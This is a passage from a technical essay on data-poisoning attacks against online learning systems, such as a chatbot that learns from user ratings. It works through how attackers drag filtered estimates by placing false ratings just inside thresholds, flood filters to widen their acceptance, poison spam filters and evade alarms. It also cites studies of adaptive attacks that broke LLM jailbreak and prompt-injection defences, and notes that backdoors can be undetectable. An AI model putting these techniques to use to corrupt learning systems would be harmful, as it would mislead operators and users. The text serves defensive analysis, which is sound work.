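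Chance and timing can start a runaway even when the share of poison is below 32%. With 30% poison, the estimate balances at 1.53, but above 2.53 false ratings again push it up more strongly than honest ratings pull it back. Two false ratings in a row are enough to move the estimate from 1.53 to 2.53. With 10% poison, this threshold is about 4. An attacker who submits eight false ratings before any honest ones arrive moves the estimate from 0 to 4.6. The filter then rejects about 96% of honest ratings, so a 10% share of false ratings is enough to keep the estimate rising on average.

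The same calculation works for other filters:

| Filter | False ratings needed to move the estimate by 6, with no honest ratings | Balance point with 10% poison | Attacker's share that causes runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No limit | Any |
| Reject if more than 2.88 from the estimate | 11 | 0.34 | 32% |
| Clip at 2.88 from the estimate | 11 | 0.32 | 50% |
| Soft weight | 27 | 0.19 | 48% |
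| Reject if more than 2.88 from 0 | Impossible | 0.29 | None |

Clipping is no better than rejection against an attacker acting alone, but it is much less prone to a runaway, because an honest rating far below the estimate still pulls it down by the maximum amount. The soft weight is almost as resistant, because ratings lose influence gradually as they get further from the estimate. With 10% poison, the point of no return is about 40 instead of 4. These figures also assume that the prior variance stays at 0.25.

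The filter in the last row keeps its accepted region fixed around a value from trusted data, as the slab and centroid filters do. The estimate cannot exceed 2.88, whatever the attacker's share. But if users' real preference moved to 6, the filter would reject nearly all their ratings until the operator updated it.

### The same limit in control systems

Engineers who protect power grids and water plants reached these results by another route. In their problem, an attacker falsifies sensor readings. A Kalman filter estimates the state of the plant, and an alarm checks the gap r between each reading and its prediction. The common chi-squared alarm goes off when

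r²/Σ > α,

where Σ is the variance of the gap when nobody is attacking. For one sensor and a false alarm rate of 1%, α is 6.63, the square of 2.576, so this is the 99% test again. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, gave the exact conditions under which an attacker can destabilise such a system without setting off its alarm.

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, calculated how large an error an undetected attacker can cause ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment). They assume an attacker who knows everything about the system and controls every sensor. For a single quantity, and leaving out noise, the largest error after each reading is

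new error = F × old error + L√(Σα),

where L is the gain and F describes how the quantity changes between readings. With F equal to 1, L to 0.2 and Σ to 1.25, the second term is the 0.58 from the running example.

If F is below 1, the error can't exceed 0.58/(1 − F). For example, if preferences faded towards neutral by a tenth between ratings (F = 0.9) and the gain stayed at 0.2, the attacker could never move the estimate by more than 5.8. If F is exactly 1, meaning preferences don't tend to return to an old value, a constant push in one direction moves the estimate without limit. If F is above 1, the error grows without limit.

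A test with a memory can do better than one that looks at each reading separately. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total S, updated by

S ← max(0, S + r²/Σ − b),

and sounds an alarm when S passes a threshold. The honest average of r²/Σ is 1 for a single sensor, so b has to be larger than that. If b is 1.5 and the attacker supplies every rating, the largest gap that can continue indefinitely is about 1.37. Each rating then moves the estimate by 0.27, less than half as far as before. The attacker can move it slightly faster at first, until the total approaches the threshold.

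This advantage shrinks when most ratings are honest. If the attacker supplies a tenth of them, the nine honest ratings between false ones bring the total down again, so each false rating can have a gap of about 2.7, nearly the full 2.88. A CUSUM test on all the traffic would therefore add little protection against a small group of attackers. A separate test for each account or subject should work better, because fewer honest ratings would dilute the false ones.

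Honest data cause a false alarm about 1% of the time, so an attacker who controls every reading and avoids every alarm may be noticed because the false alarms stop. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, therefore also studied attacks that reproduce the normal alarm rate. They found that an operator who watches only this rate has no protection against rare but enormous false readings, since the attacker can send one whenever a false alarm is due. These readings can affect a control system that keeps using a reading after it triggers an alarm. A filter that discards rejected readings blocks this attack.

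Murguia and Ruths also chose the gain to minimize an attacker's influence while meeting a minimum standard for performance without an attack. The standard is needed because a gain of zero would remove the attacker's influence entirely, but the system would then learn nothing from its sensors. An operator of a learning loop could choose an update size in the same way.

Checking the whole distribution of gaps doesn't solve the problem either. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* describes an attacker who reverses the sign of every gap, so that a reading 1 above its prediction arrives as 1 below. Normal gaps are symmetric around zero, so reversing them leaves their distribution unchanged. A chi-squared alarm is no more likely to go off, yet the filter receives the worst possible information. This attack requires intercepting everyone's readings, which a chatbot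 user can't do.

### What counts as a fair test

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed comparing detectors by how much damage an attacker can do without being detected, at a given rate of false alarms. Under this measure, detectors get no credit for catching careless attackers. The researchers applied it to a water-treatment test plant, data from a working industrial system, and simulations. Tests that took past readings into account generally limited the damage better than tests of single readings, which most earlier research had used.

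They also showed how uninformative a detection rate can be. Their detector with a memory easily caught a series of random attacks on the plant and would have scored 100%, but none of those attacks was designed to avoid it.

Researchers have repeatedly overestimated how well machine-learning defences withstand attacks designed against them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts how ten adversarial-input detectors failed once attackers targeted the statistic each one measured. A later study of nine defences from a single conference found that seven only appeared robust, and thirteen more then failed in a similar exercise. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated methods and human attackers. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*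 (2025) found that attacks designed for a perplexity filter did much better against it than attacks designed for other defences.

Most of these defences try to prevent evasion rather than poisoning, so their failure rates don't apply directly to poisoning filters. Both kinds of filter are vulnerable for the same reason, which is that an attacker who can learn or probe the rule can design inputs to pass it. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested a filter for text-summarisation data that looks for examples with unusual influence on the model. It caught 90.4% of poisoned examples, but only 73.8% when the attacker spread them across all levels of influence. A separate check of the finished models still identified every poisoned one, though the average score of 8.1 was not far above the threshold of 7.5.

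According to *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, researchers often choose low poisoning rates without any common standard, which makes defences look better. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that some inputs are much easier to poison than others, and that a defender can identify them in advance from the clean model. Averages can hide these weaknesses, so an operator should test a filter on the subjects where honest data is scarcest as well as on overall traffic.

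An attack adapted to the defence is sometimes weaker than an unadapted one, so a defence has to handle both kinds. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the unadapted attack did better in eight of 24 comparisons.

Changing an attack to evade a filter can also make the attack less effective. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters poisoned pairs of images and text, and its evaluation included attackers who altered the images to look more consistent with their surroundings. These attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a filter. A filter that forces attackers to make such changes reduces the damage even if it detects nothing. Testers can measure this only if they also run each adapted attack against an undefended model.

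## When the filter learns from the data it screens

A filter compares each input with a prior, which the operator can either freeze or update with accepted data. A frozen prior will cause the filter to reject honest users once their preferences change, but updating it means an attacker can poison the filter along with the model.

### A real change and a flood of false ratings

Suppose the belief is N(0, 0.25) and a redesign moves users' true preference to 6. The 99% test then rejects all but about one in 1,100 honest ratings, and an accepted rating moves the estimate by less than 0.6.

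A common remedy is to let the uncertainty grow. Suppose the operator adds 0.05 to the variance before every rating, whether or not the filter accepted the last one. After n rejections in a row, the filter accepts ratings within

2.576 × √(1.25 + 0.05n)

of its estimate. This limit passes 6 after 84 rejections. Honest ratings vary, so a low one usually gets through sooner, after about 35.

After 84 rejections the prior variance is 4.45 and the gain has risen from 0.2 to 0.82, so the next rating of 6 moves the estimate by 4.9. That is a good response to a redesign, but an attacker could cause the same move by sending 84 absurd ratings for the filter to reject, and then a 6. If the true preference were still 0, the filter would then reject 92% of honest ratings.

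Flooding is slow, and an attacker who knows the estimate can move it as far with nine ratings placed just inside the threshold. A flood also fails if honest ratings keep arriving, because each one the filter accepts brings the variance back below 1. Flooding is therefore mainly a danger on subjects that few other people rate. If the uncertainty grows with time instead of with the number of ratings, the attacker doesn't need a flood. At 0.05 an hour, the filter opens this wide on any subject that nobody has rated for three and a half days.

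The operator could stop the variance from growing during rejections, but then the filter would keep rejecting inputs from honest users after a redesign. No rule based only on the numbers can treat a run of sixes from honest users differently from the same run sent by an attacker.

### Outliers and changepoints

Changepoint detection looks for moments when the process that produces the data changes abruptly. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. Their algorithm keeps a separate belief for each possible run length. For each new observation, it:

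1. calculates the observation's probability under each belief;
2. multiplies each run's weight by that probability, and by the probability 1 − H that the run continues;
3. gives the remaining share, H, to a new run that starts from the original prior;
4. rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and updates the beliefs of the continuing runs.

H is the hazard rate, the chance of a change at each step. In two of their three experiments, Adams and MacKay set it to 1/250. The overall prediction is an average over all the runs, weighted by their probabilities.

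In the running example, the established run predicts N(0, 1.25) and a new run starts from a vague prior of N(0, 25). A rating of 6 has a density of 0.0000002 under the established run and 0.039 under the new one. Even with H at 1/250, the odds that a change has just happened are about 790 to 1. The new run has a gain of 0.96, so the estimate jumps to about 5.8, whereas an unfiltered update would have moved it to 1.2. If the next rating is an honest 0, the estimate falls back to about 0.7, so the damage doesn't last on a subject that is rated often.

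Non-Bayesian versions have this weakness too. *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) notes that many traditional methods fit outliers by inferring extra changes. It shows that, among methods that minimise a penalised loss, only those with a bounded loss can withstand arbitrarily extreme outliers. With a bounded loss, an observation beyond a certain distance counts no more than one at that distance.

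*Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018) introduced the first outlier-robust version of Bayesian online changepoint detection, but that version was slow because it needed new approximations for every run at every step. Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, derived an exact update that is more than ten times faster. It fits the slope of the log-density instead of the density and gives extreme observations less weight.

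In tests on simulated streams of 600 observations with six changes and 2% outliers, an average of 91% of the changes the method reported were real, compared with 60% for the standard method. The method found 88% of the real changes, while the standard method found 83%. Its average detection delay was 1.6 observations, compared with 1.05 for the standard method, but the delays varied so much across the ten runs that this difference may be due to chance.

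One of Altamirano and colleagues' examples comes from a real attack in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index fell by 150 points within seconds and then recovered. The standard method flagged three changes that day and the robust one flagged none. However, in all their experiments they chose one of the robust method's settings using the full dataset, which an online system would not have. They report that the results were not very sensitive to that setting.

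*Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) uses an algorithm that checks, after each observation, whether one of the most recent points was an outlier. The algorithm recalculates everything without that point and drops it if the outlier explanation is probable enough, so later data can correct an earlier decision.

Both approaches use duration to tell outliers from real changes, but an attacker can make a false signal last by repeating it. A busy subject provides one more clue, because honest ratings near 0 keep arriving during an attack but stop after a real change. A quiet subject may receive no ratings except the attacker's.

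### Poisoned spam filters

Email users faced this problem two decades ago with Bayesian spam filters that learned from the mail they sorted. Most early attacks tried to evade the filters. In 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming reported that when he added random words to spam, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He did better by including a hidden image that let him track which messages had arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had found a small set of words that would get spam past that user's filter.

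The same year, Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam that a filter trained on. The filter's precision, the share of the messages it marked as spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), showed how far such poisoning could go. Their target was SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, in an organisation that retrains it every week or so on everyone's mail. The attacker writes emails that the organisation correctly labels as spam. For each word w, SpamBayes calculates the score

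f(w) = [s x + N(w) P(w)] / [s + N(w)].

Here N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word w. P(w) is the share of spam that contains w, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains w. The prior guess is x, and its strength is s. A score near 1 suggests spam.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and a word appears in five of the legitimate ones and no spam. With x at 0.5 and s at 1, the word's score is 0.08. An attacker then sends 100 emails that each contain an entire dictionary, and after retraining the score is 0.95. The prior counts as only one email, so it barely changes the result. Because each attack email contains most of the language and an honest email contains only a tiny part, 100 attack emails can outweigh thousands of honest ones on any rare word.

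In the experiments, the attacker supplied 1% of the training messages and filled them with 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups. SpamBayes then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the attack's size, since at 2% of messages it contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. The attacker aimed to make the filter reject legitimate mail until users switched it off, which would let the spam through as well.

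A focused attack blocks one particular email. For example, a company could send spam containing a rival's name and products so that the rival's bid never reaches the customer. With 300 attack emails added to 5,000 ordinary ones, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification in 60% of cases, though the test used only 20 target emails.

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first, Reject on Negative Impact, is the one-example-at-a-time test that Baracaldo and colleagues later extended to groups. It trains the filter on 20 random messages with and without the suspect email, compares the results on 50 others, and repeats this five times. Each dictionary email caused the filter to misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam caused it to misclassify at most 4.4 more. In a small test with 120 ordinary spam messages,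 a threshold between these two values caught every dictionary email without a false alarm. The defence could not detect focused attacks, because the target email had not arrived yet and the 50 validation messages might not contain anything like it.

The second defence set the filter's thresholds from its training data, including the poisoned messages. The filter stopped marking legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when only 1% of the messages were poisoned.

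In 2005, however, Lowd and Meek found that retraining stopped all the attacks they tried, even when the new training data was poisoned. Their attacks relied on words that a fixed filter scored as legitimate, and retraining changed those scores. By contrast, the attacks by Nelson and colleagues work only if the filter retrains.

### How quickly an attacker can drag an average

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov calculated how much an attacker gains when a detector discards old data. The detector accepts any point within a fixed radius of the average of its past data. As with the 99% test, the attacker does best by placing every point on the edge of the accepted region.

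If the detector starts with n points and keeps every point it receives, i attack points can move its centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If it keeps a fixed number of points, replacing an old point with each new one, the attack points move the centre by i/n radii. The table applies these formulas to a detector with 1,000 points and an attacker who supplies all the new data.

| Distance to move the centre | Attack points if it keeps all data | Attack points if it keeps only 1,000 |
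|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | About 200 | 180 |
| 1 radius | About 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | About 19,000 | 3,000 |

A long memory makes distant targets far harder for the attacker to reach, but it also prevents the detector from adapting to real change. Replacing the old point nearest to the new one, to keep the data varied, doesn't help, because the attacker's progress is still linear and gets faster as the number of dimensions rises.

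The first row of the table matters most in practice. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of web server attack against ordinary web traffic, and each lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. At that distance, a long memory gives almost no protection. In theory, an attacker sharing the stream with honest traffic would need to supply between 5.5% and 15% of it, depending on the attack. In a simulation of one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

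To prevent a runaway, Kloft and Laskov suggest monitoring the false alarm rate, which rises as the centre drifts away from the honest data. If this rate exceeds a limit α, the operator loads a safe earlier version and switches learning off for a while. If the attacker controls a share ν of the data, the average displacement then cannot exceed

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

With ν at 10% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.117 radii, compared with 0.111 if the detector never rejected an honest point. The safeguard therefore prevents a runaway, but it does not stop an attacker whose target is closer than 0.117 radii.

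To measure false alarms, the operator has to know which rejected inputs were harmless, so the experimenters used a separate set of harmless requests. If an operator counted rejections in live traffic instead, attackers could send junk to set off the alarm and stop the model from learning.

### Poisoning with genuine data

All these attackers add data of their own. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, consider one who only deletes genuine observations or copies them. Each observation yᵢ gets a whole-number weight wᵢ, where 0 deletes it, 1 leaves it alone and 2 duplicates it. The posterior becomes

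p_w(θ) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ p(yᵢ | θ)^(wᵢ).

In this attack, the attacker picks the weights in the same kind of weighted likelihood that WoLF uses as a defence. The attacker chooses a target posterior and a maximum number of changes, then looks for the weights that bring the real posterior closest to the target in KL divergence. If fractional weights are allowed, this is a convex problem, which the attacker can solve step by step using random samples from the two posteriors. The attacker then rounds the weights to whole numbers.

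Suppose the filter in the running example has received ten honest ratings: 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and their negatives. Its estimate is 0. If an attacker deletes the three lowest ratings and duplicates the three highest, the estimate rises to 0.46, almost one prior standard deviation. Every remaining rating is genuine and would pass the 99% test.

A few changes can alter the result even in a large dataset. Carreau and colleagues reanalysed a trial of small loans to 16,560 businesses in Mexico. The original data gave an average effect on profits of −4.71, with a 95% interval that included zero. After 20 deletions or duplications, the effect was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43, so a policymaker might have expanded the programme. The attack can also be selective. With 30 changes to a set of 404 Boston house prices, it cut the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8 and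 left the effect of a house's age almost unchanged.

In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) let the attacker target a single feature of the posterior, such as the mean or variance of one quantity, instead of having to specify a whole target posterior. The algorithm finds which observations to delete by measuring how strongly each one's log-likelihood rises and falls with that quantity across the posterior.

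The same method can reverse a decision. A Bayesian decision-maker chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so the attacker only has to change which action that is. In one example, a regulator uses radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota to decide whether a new home needs treatment. Treatment costs 2,000, and the expected health cost without it is 2,188. Deleting seven homes from the data lowers the expected health cost to 1,976, so the regulator leaves the new home untreated. All seven are in other counties, but deleting them still affects the estimate because the model shares information between counties. Naveiro and colleagues chose a home where the decision was already fairly close, so most decisions would be harder to reverse.

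Their attack on variance may be the most worrying one for a filter. In a simulated regression, it increased the posterior variance of one coefficient more than tenfold while keeping the mean close to its original value. If the prior variance in the running example rose tenfold, the filter would accept ratings up to 4.8 from its estimate, and a single rating could move the estimate by 3.4 instead of 0.58. An alarm based only on the estimate would not go off beforehand. The running example is partly protected because its noise variance is known, so its uncertainty depends only on how many ratings it has accepted. A model that also estimates the noise from its data doesn't have this protection.

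Both papers assume a white-box attacker who knows the data, the prior and the likelihood. To reverse a decision, the attacker must also know the decision-maker's utilities. The prior may be the least important of these, since Carreau and colleagues found that attacks on the house prices selected similar points under two different priors. A chatbot's users, unlike this attacker, cannot see or delete other people's data. They could copy plausible ratings through several accounts, and they might achieve something like deletion by moving the filter until it rejects the honest ratings they want to remove, though neither paper tests this.

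Defences against poisoning are undeveloped. Removing duplicates also removes honest data that happens to be identical, and it doesn't protect against deletions. Naveiro and colleagues point out that existing Bayesian defences with a model of the attacker address evasion, and they suggest extending these defences to poisoning.

### Trusted data, delay and rollback

After 84 rejections in a row, the operator could build a trusted set by asking a few verified people for ratings. One such rating is usually enough to tell whether the true preference is 6 or 0, which the live ratings cannot show, because the two values are six standard deviations apart. Small shifts take many more ratings to detect. An attacker with 10% of the ratings can hold the estimate about 0.34 too high under the 99% test. The operator needs about 130 verified ratings on that subject alone to have a 90% chance of noticing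 this, with a 1% chance of a false alarm.

The trusted ratings must also be recent, or the operator will mistake a real change for an attack. They must cover the subject under attack too, a requirement that the test of each email's impact did not meet.

Kloft and Laskov suggest another defense, which is to store new data, for 24 hours for instance, before the detector learns from it. The filter can then test the whole batch against its earlier belief, so false data early in the batch can't shift the boundary for what follows. Suppose a batch has 80 ratings and the first eight are false. If the filter handles them one at a time with a gain of 0.2, those eight can move the estimate to 4.6 before any honest rating arrives. If it tests them as a batch, none of them can exceed 2.88, and if the 72 honest ratings average 0, the estimate moves only to 0.27. However, the attacker can try again with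 the next batch, and a 24-hour delay is long for a loop like Cursor's, which updates every five hours.

The operator can also keep a frozen prior beside the moving one. Adams and MacKay's algorithm already does this, since every new run starts from the original prior. A simpler version updates the estimate as usual until it is more than 1.5 from its frozen value, then stops updating until trusted ratings confirm the change. A long series of rejections should also trigger a check against trusted ratings, because the estimate may not move at all after a large change.

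An attacker who sends ratings just inside the threshold would set off this alarm on the third rating. The attacker could still move the estimate anywhere within 1.5, or set off alarms on purpose to use up the operator's trusted ratings. The limit disappears if the operator automatically re-centers the frozen prior on the latest estimate after each cycle, as it does when an operator keeps resetting the reference policy.

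Undoing an attack that gets through is easy for a simple average, because the operator can subtract the false ratings and recalculate. But a neural network's later updates depend on its earlier ones, so the operator has to reload a checkpoint from before the attack and retrain on everything since. With an update every five hours, an attack that goes unnoticed for a week affects about 33 checkpoints.

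The operator needs to roll the filter back to the same point as the model, or the filter will screen the data again using its poisoned belief. The operator also needs the inputs that the filter rejected during the attack. After the flood in the running example, these include 92% of the honest ratings. An operator who has deleted them can restore the old estimate but not what the model has learned from users since.

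Automatic rollback is risky for the same reason a frozen prior is. If preferences really have changed, a rule that reloads the last safe version whenever rejections rise will keep restoring an outdated model.

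## What can be proved about filtered online learning

A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including attacks that no one has thought to test in experiments. The theorem behind WoLF bounds the effect of one false observation, and the theorems on accepted regions show which models an attacker can reach. An operator also needs to know how much damage, some of it unavoidable, an attacker can do by supplying a steady share of the data.

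### Poison that no filter can detect

Suppose honest ratings follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and an attacker supplies 10% of all ratings. The operator wants to know whether users' true average preference is 0 or 0.28. The attacker can make the two cases produce the same data:

1. Let p₀ and p₁ be the densities of N(0, 1) and N(0.28, 1). They cross at 0.14, with p₀ higher below that point and p₁ higher above it.
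2. The area by which one density exceeds the other is their total variation distance. For means that differ by δ, it equals 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below x. Here it is 0.111.
3. If the true preference is 0, honest ratings contribute 0.9p₀. The attacker submits ratings above 0.14 to fill the gap between 0.9p₀ and 0.9p₁. This takes 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.1 of all ratings, which is the attacker's whole share.
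4. If the true preference is 0.28, the attacker submits ratings below 0.14 to fill the gap on that side.
5. Either way, the combined density is 0.9 times the larger of p₀ and p₁.

Any estimate is at least 0.14 away from one of the two possible truths, so no filter that uses only the ratings can guarantee a smaller error. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives the general rule that, at a contamination rate of ε, an attacker can make two distributions indistinguishable if their total variation distance is ε/(1 − ε). For small ε, the smallest error that can be guaranteed for a normal mean is therefore about 1.25ε.

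The median reaches this limit. If every false rating is extremely high, 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%, of honest ratings fall below the median, which is again 0.14. The same share of poison moved the running example's estimate by 0.34 under the 99% test and 0.19 under the soft weight, so the soft weight is close to the best possible result.

More data helps only until the random error in the average is as small as the limit. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) states that, for a mean with p dimensions and n observations, the squared error is at least on the order of p/n or ε², whichever is larger. The table shows where the two kinds of error are equal for a single rating scale.

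| Share of poison | Smallest error any method can guarantee | Ratings at which random error is this small |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | About 6,200 |
| 10% | 0.14 | About 50 |
| 30% | 0.57 | About 3 |
| 50% | No guarantee | None |

*RoPoLL* (2026) applies the same argument to panels of language models that judge answers. The lower limit does not depend on how many scores each judge gives, but the proven guarantee for the geometric median, which extends the median to several dimensions, weakens with the square root of that number.

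The limit also applies to simple accept-or-reject feedback. In the earlier autocomplete example, one reaction in sixteen was false and the observed acceptance rate was 25%. The honest rate could be 20%, if every false reaction is an acceptance, or 26.7%, if every false reaction is a rejection. The model should withhold the suggestion in the first case and show it in the second, but the reactions alone cannot distinguish them. The same holds when a large language model produces the suggestion. For open-ended answers the limit is harder to interpret, because an operator can't tell from an error of 0.14 in an average rating how much the model's behaviour will change.

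### What a prior or a trusted set changes

The derivation assumes the operator has no other evidence about whether the truth is 0 or 0.28. The prior N(0, 0.25) adds little, since it makes 0 only 1.17 times as probable as 0.28. If the operator considers the two attacks equally likely, the odds are still 1.17 to 1 after a million ratings. To favour 0 by 100 to 1, the prior would need a standard deviation of about 0.09, which would make it as precise as the average of 118 verified ratings.

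With a trusted set, the assumption that the attacker can contaminate all the data no longer holds. About 190 verified ratings would give the operator a 90% chance of telling 0 from 0.28, with a 1% chance of a false alarm. Account histories can also help, because they provide evidence beyond a rating's value, which the derivation treats as the only clue to whether the rating is false.

The contamination limit holds even with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers have also shown that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. That attacker, unlike a chatbot's users, controls the whole training process, and the strongest versions of the proof cover networks far simpler than a large language model.

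### A bound on an attacker who adapts

A certificate is a proven upper limit on the damage an attacker can do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, by Bose, Lessard and colleagues, describes what they believe is the first general method for calculating one against an adaptive attacker. This attacker supplies each example with probability ε and can choose any example from an allowed set, such as those a filter accepts.

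The learner updates its parameters by a rule θ′ = F(θ, z), where z is the new example. The next parameters depend only on the current ones and this example, so the process is a Markov decision process in which the attacker chooses the actions. The attacker wants to maximise the long-run average of a measure of damage, ℓ(θ).

To limit that average, the operator chooses a function λ(θ) and finds the largest possible value of

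ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

over all parameters and allowed examples. If this value is c, then the damage at each step is at most c plus the expected decrease in λ. Adding up many steps cancels all the values of λ except the first and last, and dividing by the number of steps makes those two negligible. The average damage is therefore at most c. Every suitable λ gives a valid limit, and the operator looks for the lowest one.

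In the running example, let the true preference be 0, the gain 0.2 and the contamination rate 10%, with a filter that accepts ratings within 2.88 of 0. Measure damage by the squared error. With λ(θ) = 3.56θ², the certificate is 0.34, compared with an average squared error of 0.11 without an attack. An attacker who always submits 2.88 causes an average of 0.27, so the certificate is reasonably tight. (These figures ignore the 0.4% of honest ratings that the filter rejects.)

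The theorem requires a fixed allowed set, so it doesn't cover the 99% test, whose accepted region moves with the estimate. It also assumes that the attacker's turns come at random. On a subject that gets few ratings, an attacker can send ten false ratings in a row, and a limit on the long-run average doesn't cover that case.

### Choosing a learning rule by its certificate

Bose and colleagues also use the certificate to choose the settings of a learning algorithm. They minimise

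ordinary loss + κ × certificate,

averaged over a range of plausible data distributions, where κ sets the importance of robustness. This range acts as a prior, because the operator uses it to choose the settings before any live data arrives.

Their first experiment estimates averages in 20 dimensions. The defence adds random noise to every update. They chose the shape of the noise using 10 normal distributions and tested it on 50 others. They report much smaller errors with the defence than without it, which is hard to reconcile with their equations. Independent noise in a linear update increases the squared error against any attacker who ignores the noise. In the printed formulas, it also raises both the ordinary loss and the certificate, so the rule for choosing settings should have selected no noise.

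The classification experiments provide better evidence. Linear classifiers used 30 features from a pretrained network to separate pairs of digits, clothing items or photographs, while the attacker supplied 1% to 5% of the data. For digits, the team chose the learning rate and the regularisation on four pairs, such as 4 and 9, then tested the classifier on 1 and 7. Regularisation penalises large weights, much as a normal prior centred on zero would. The team tried label flipping and two gradient-based attacks, and the damage was always below the certificate. A better attack could do more damage than these three, but not more than the certificate allows.

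The third experiment used a linear reward model trained on HelpSteer, a public collection of answers with human scores from 0 to 4. The model predicted how helpful or correct an answer was from 30 features taken from BERT, a small pretrained language model. A poor choice of learning rate and regularisation left the reward model vulnerable, according to both the certificates and the simulated attacks.

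This result comes closest to the case of a chatbot that learns from ratings, but the certificate covers only the small linear model on top of BERT, not BERT itself or a language model trained on the predicted rewards. The certificate also assumes that the honest data never changes, and a low average error doesn't rule out a backdoor on a rare subject. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

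### Certificates for poison chosen in advance

Earlier certificates covered only static attackers. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a defender who removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds poisoned points equal to a fraction ε of the clean ones. The worst possible loss is at most approximately

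min over θ of [average clean loss + ε × largest loss on any accepted point].

For any model, the attacker does best by placing all the poison at the accepted point with the largest loss. Training then minimizes the total loss. An algorithm that alternates between these two steps produces both a certificate and an attack that often comes close to the certified bound.

For pictures of the digits 1 and 7, the team gave the filter the true class averages and added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. No attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, and the certificate was 7%. When the filter instead calculated the averages from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40%. But on film reviews, which have many irrelevant features, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even with a fixed filter that used the true averages.

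With a fixed filter, the limit holds for any set of accepted points, including points an attacker chose after watching earlier models. An operator could therefore apply the limit to online learning by retraining from scratch on all the data at each update. That is practical for a linear classifier but not for a language model with a five-hour update cycle. The limit also assumes that the filter removes little useful clean data and that the error on new data is close to the training error.

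*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends certification to the training process itself, again against an attacker who knows the data, the model and all its settings. For reinforcement learning, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much effect. Their learner works only from recorded games and collects no new data. If J is the expected total reward after training on clean data, then after poisoning it is at least

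e^(−a)(J − bδ),

where b is the highest possible total reward, and a and δ describe how much the poisoned records can change the outcome. If δ is negligible, an a of 0.69 guarantees half the original reward. More poisoned records mean a larger a and a weaker guarantee.

On the Atari game Freeway, this method guaranteed at least half the reward with about 70 of the 976 recorded games (7.17%) poisoned. Liu and colleagues give 0.008% for COPA, an earlier method. Since 0.008% of 976 games is less than one game, the two percentages probably come from datasets of different sizes.

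The noise also made the players worse. On Freeway, the average score of one algorithm fell from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9, depending on the amount of noise. On Breakout, the strongest noise reduced the same algorithm's score from 385 to 268 and a second algorithm's from 389 to 103. The method trains 50 copies of each player, which would be very expensive for a large language model. An attacker who contributes to every update would keep adding poisoned records until the guarantee was useless.

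### The cost of corrupted rewards

In a multi-armed bandit, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a random reward. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) considers an attacker who sees the rewards and the learner's past choices, but must alter the rewards before seeing the current choice. The corruption level, C, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any option's reward.

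*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) studies a choice between two options whose average rewards differ by Δ. Over T rounds, the paper's algorithm has regret of order log(T)/Δ without an attack and C log(T)/Δ with one, where C is the attacker's largest change to a reward in each round, summed over all rounds. The paper also proves that an algorithm with such low regret on clean data cannot avoid regret that grows in proportion to C under attack.

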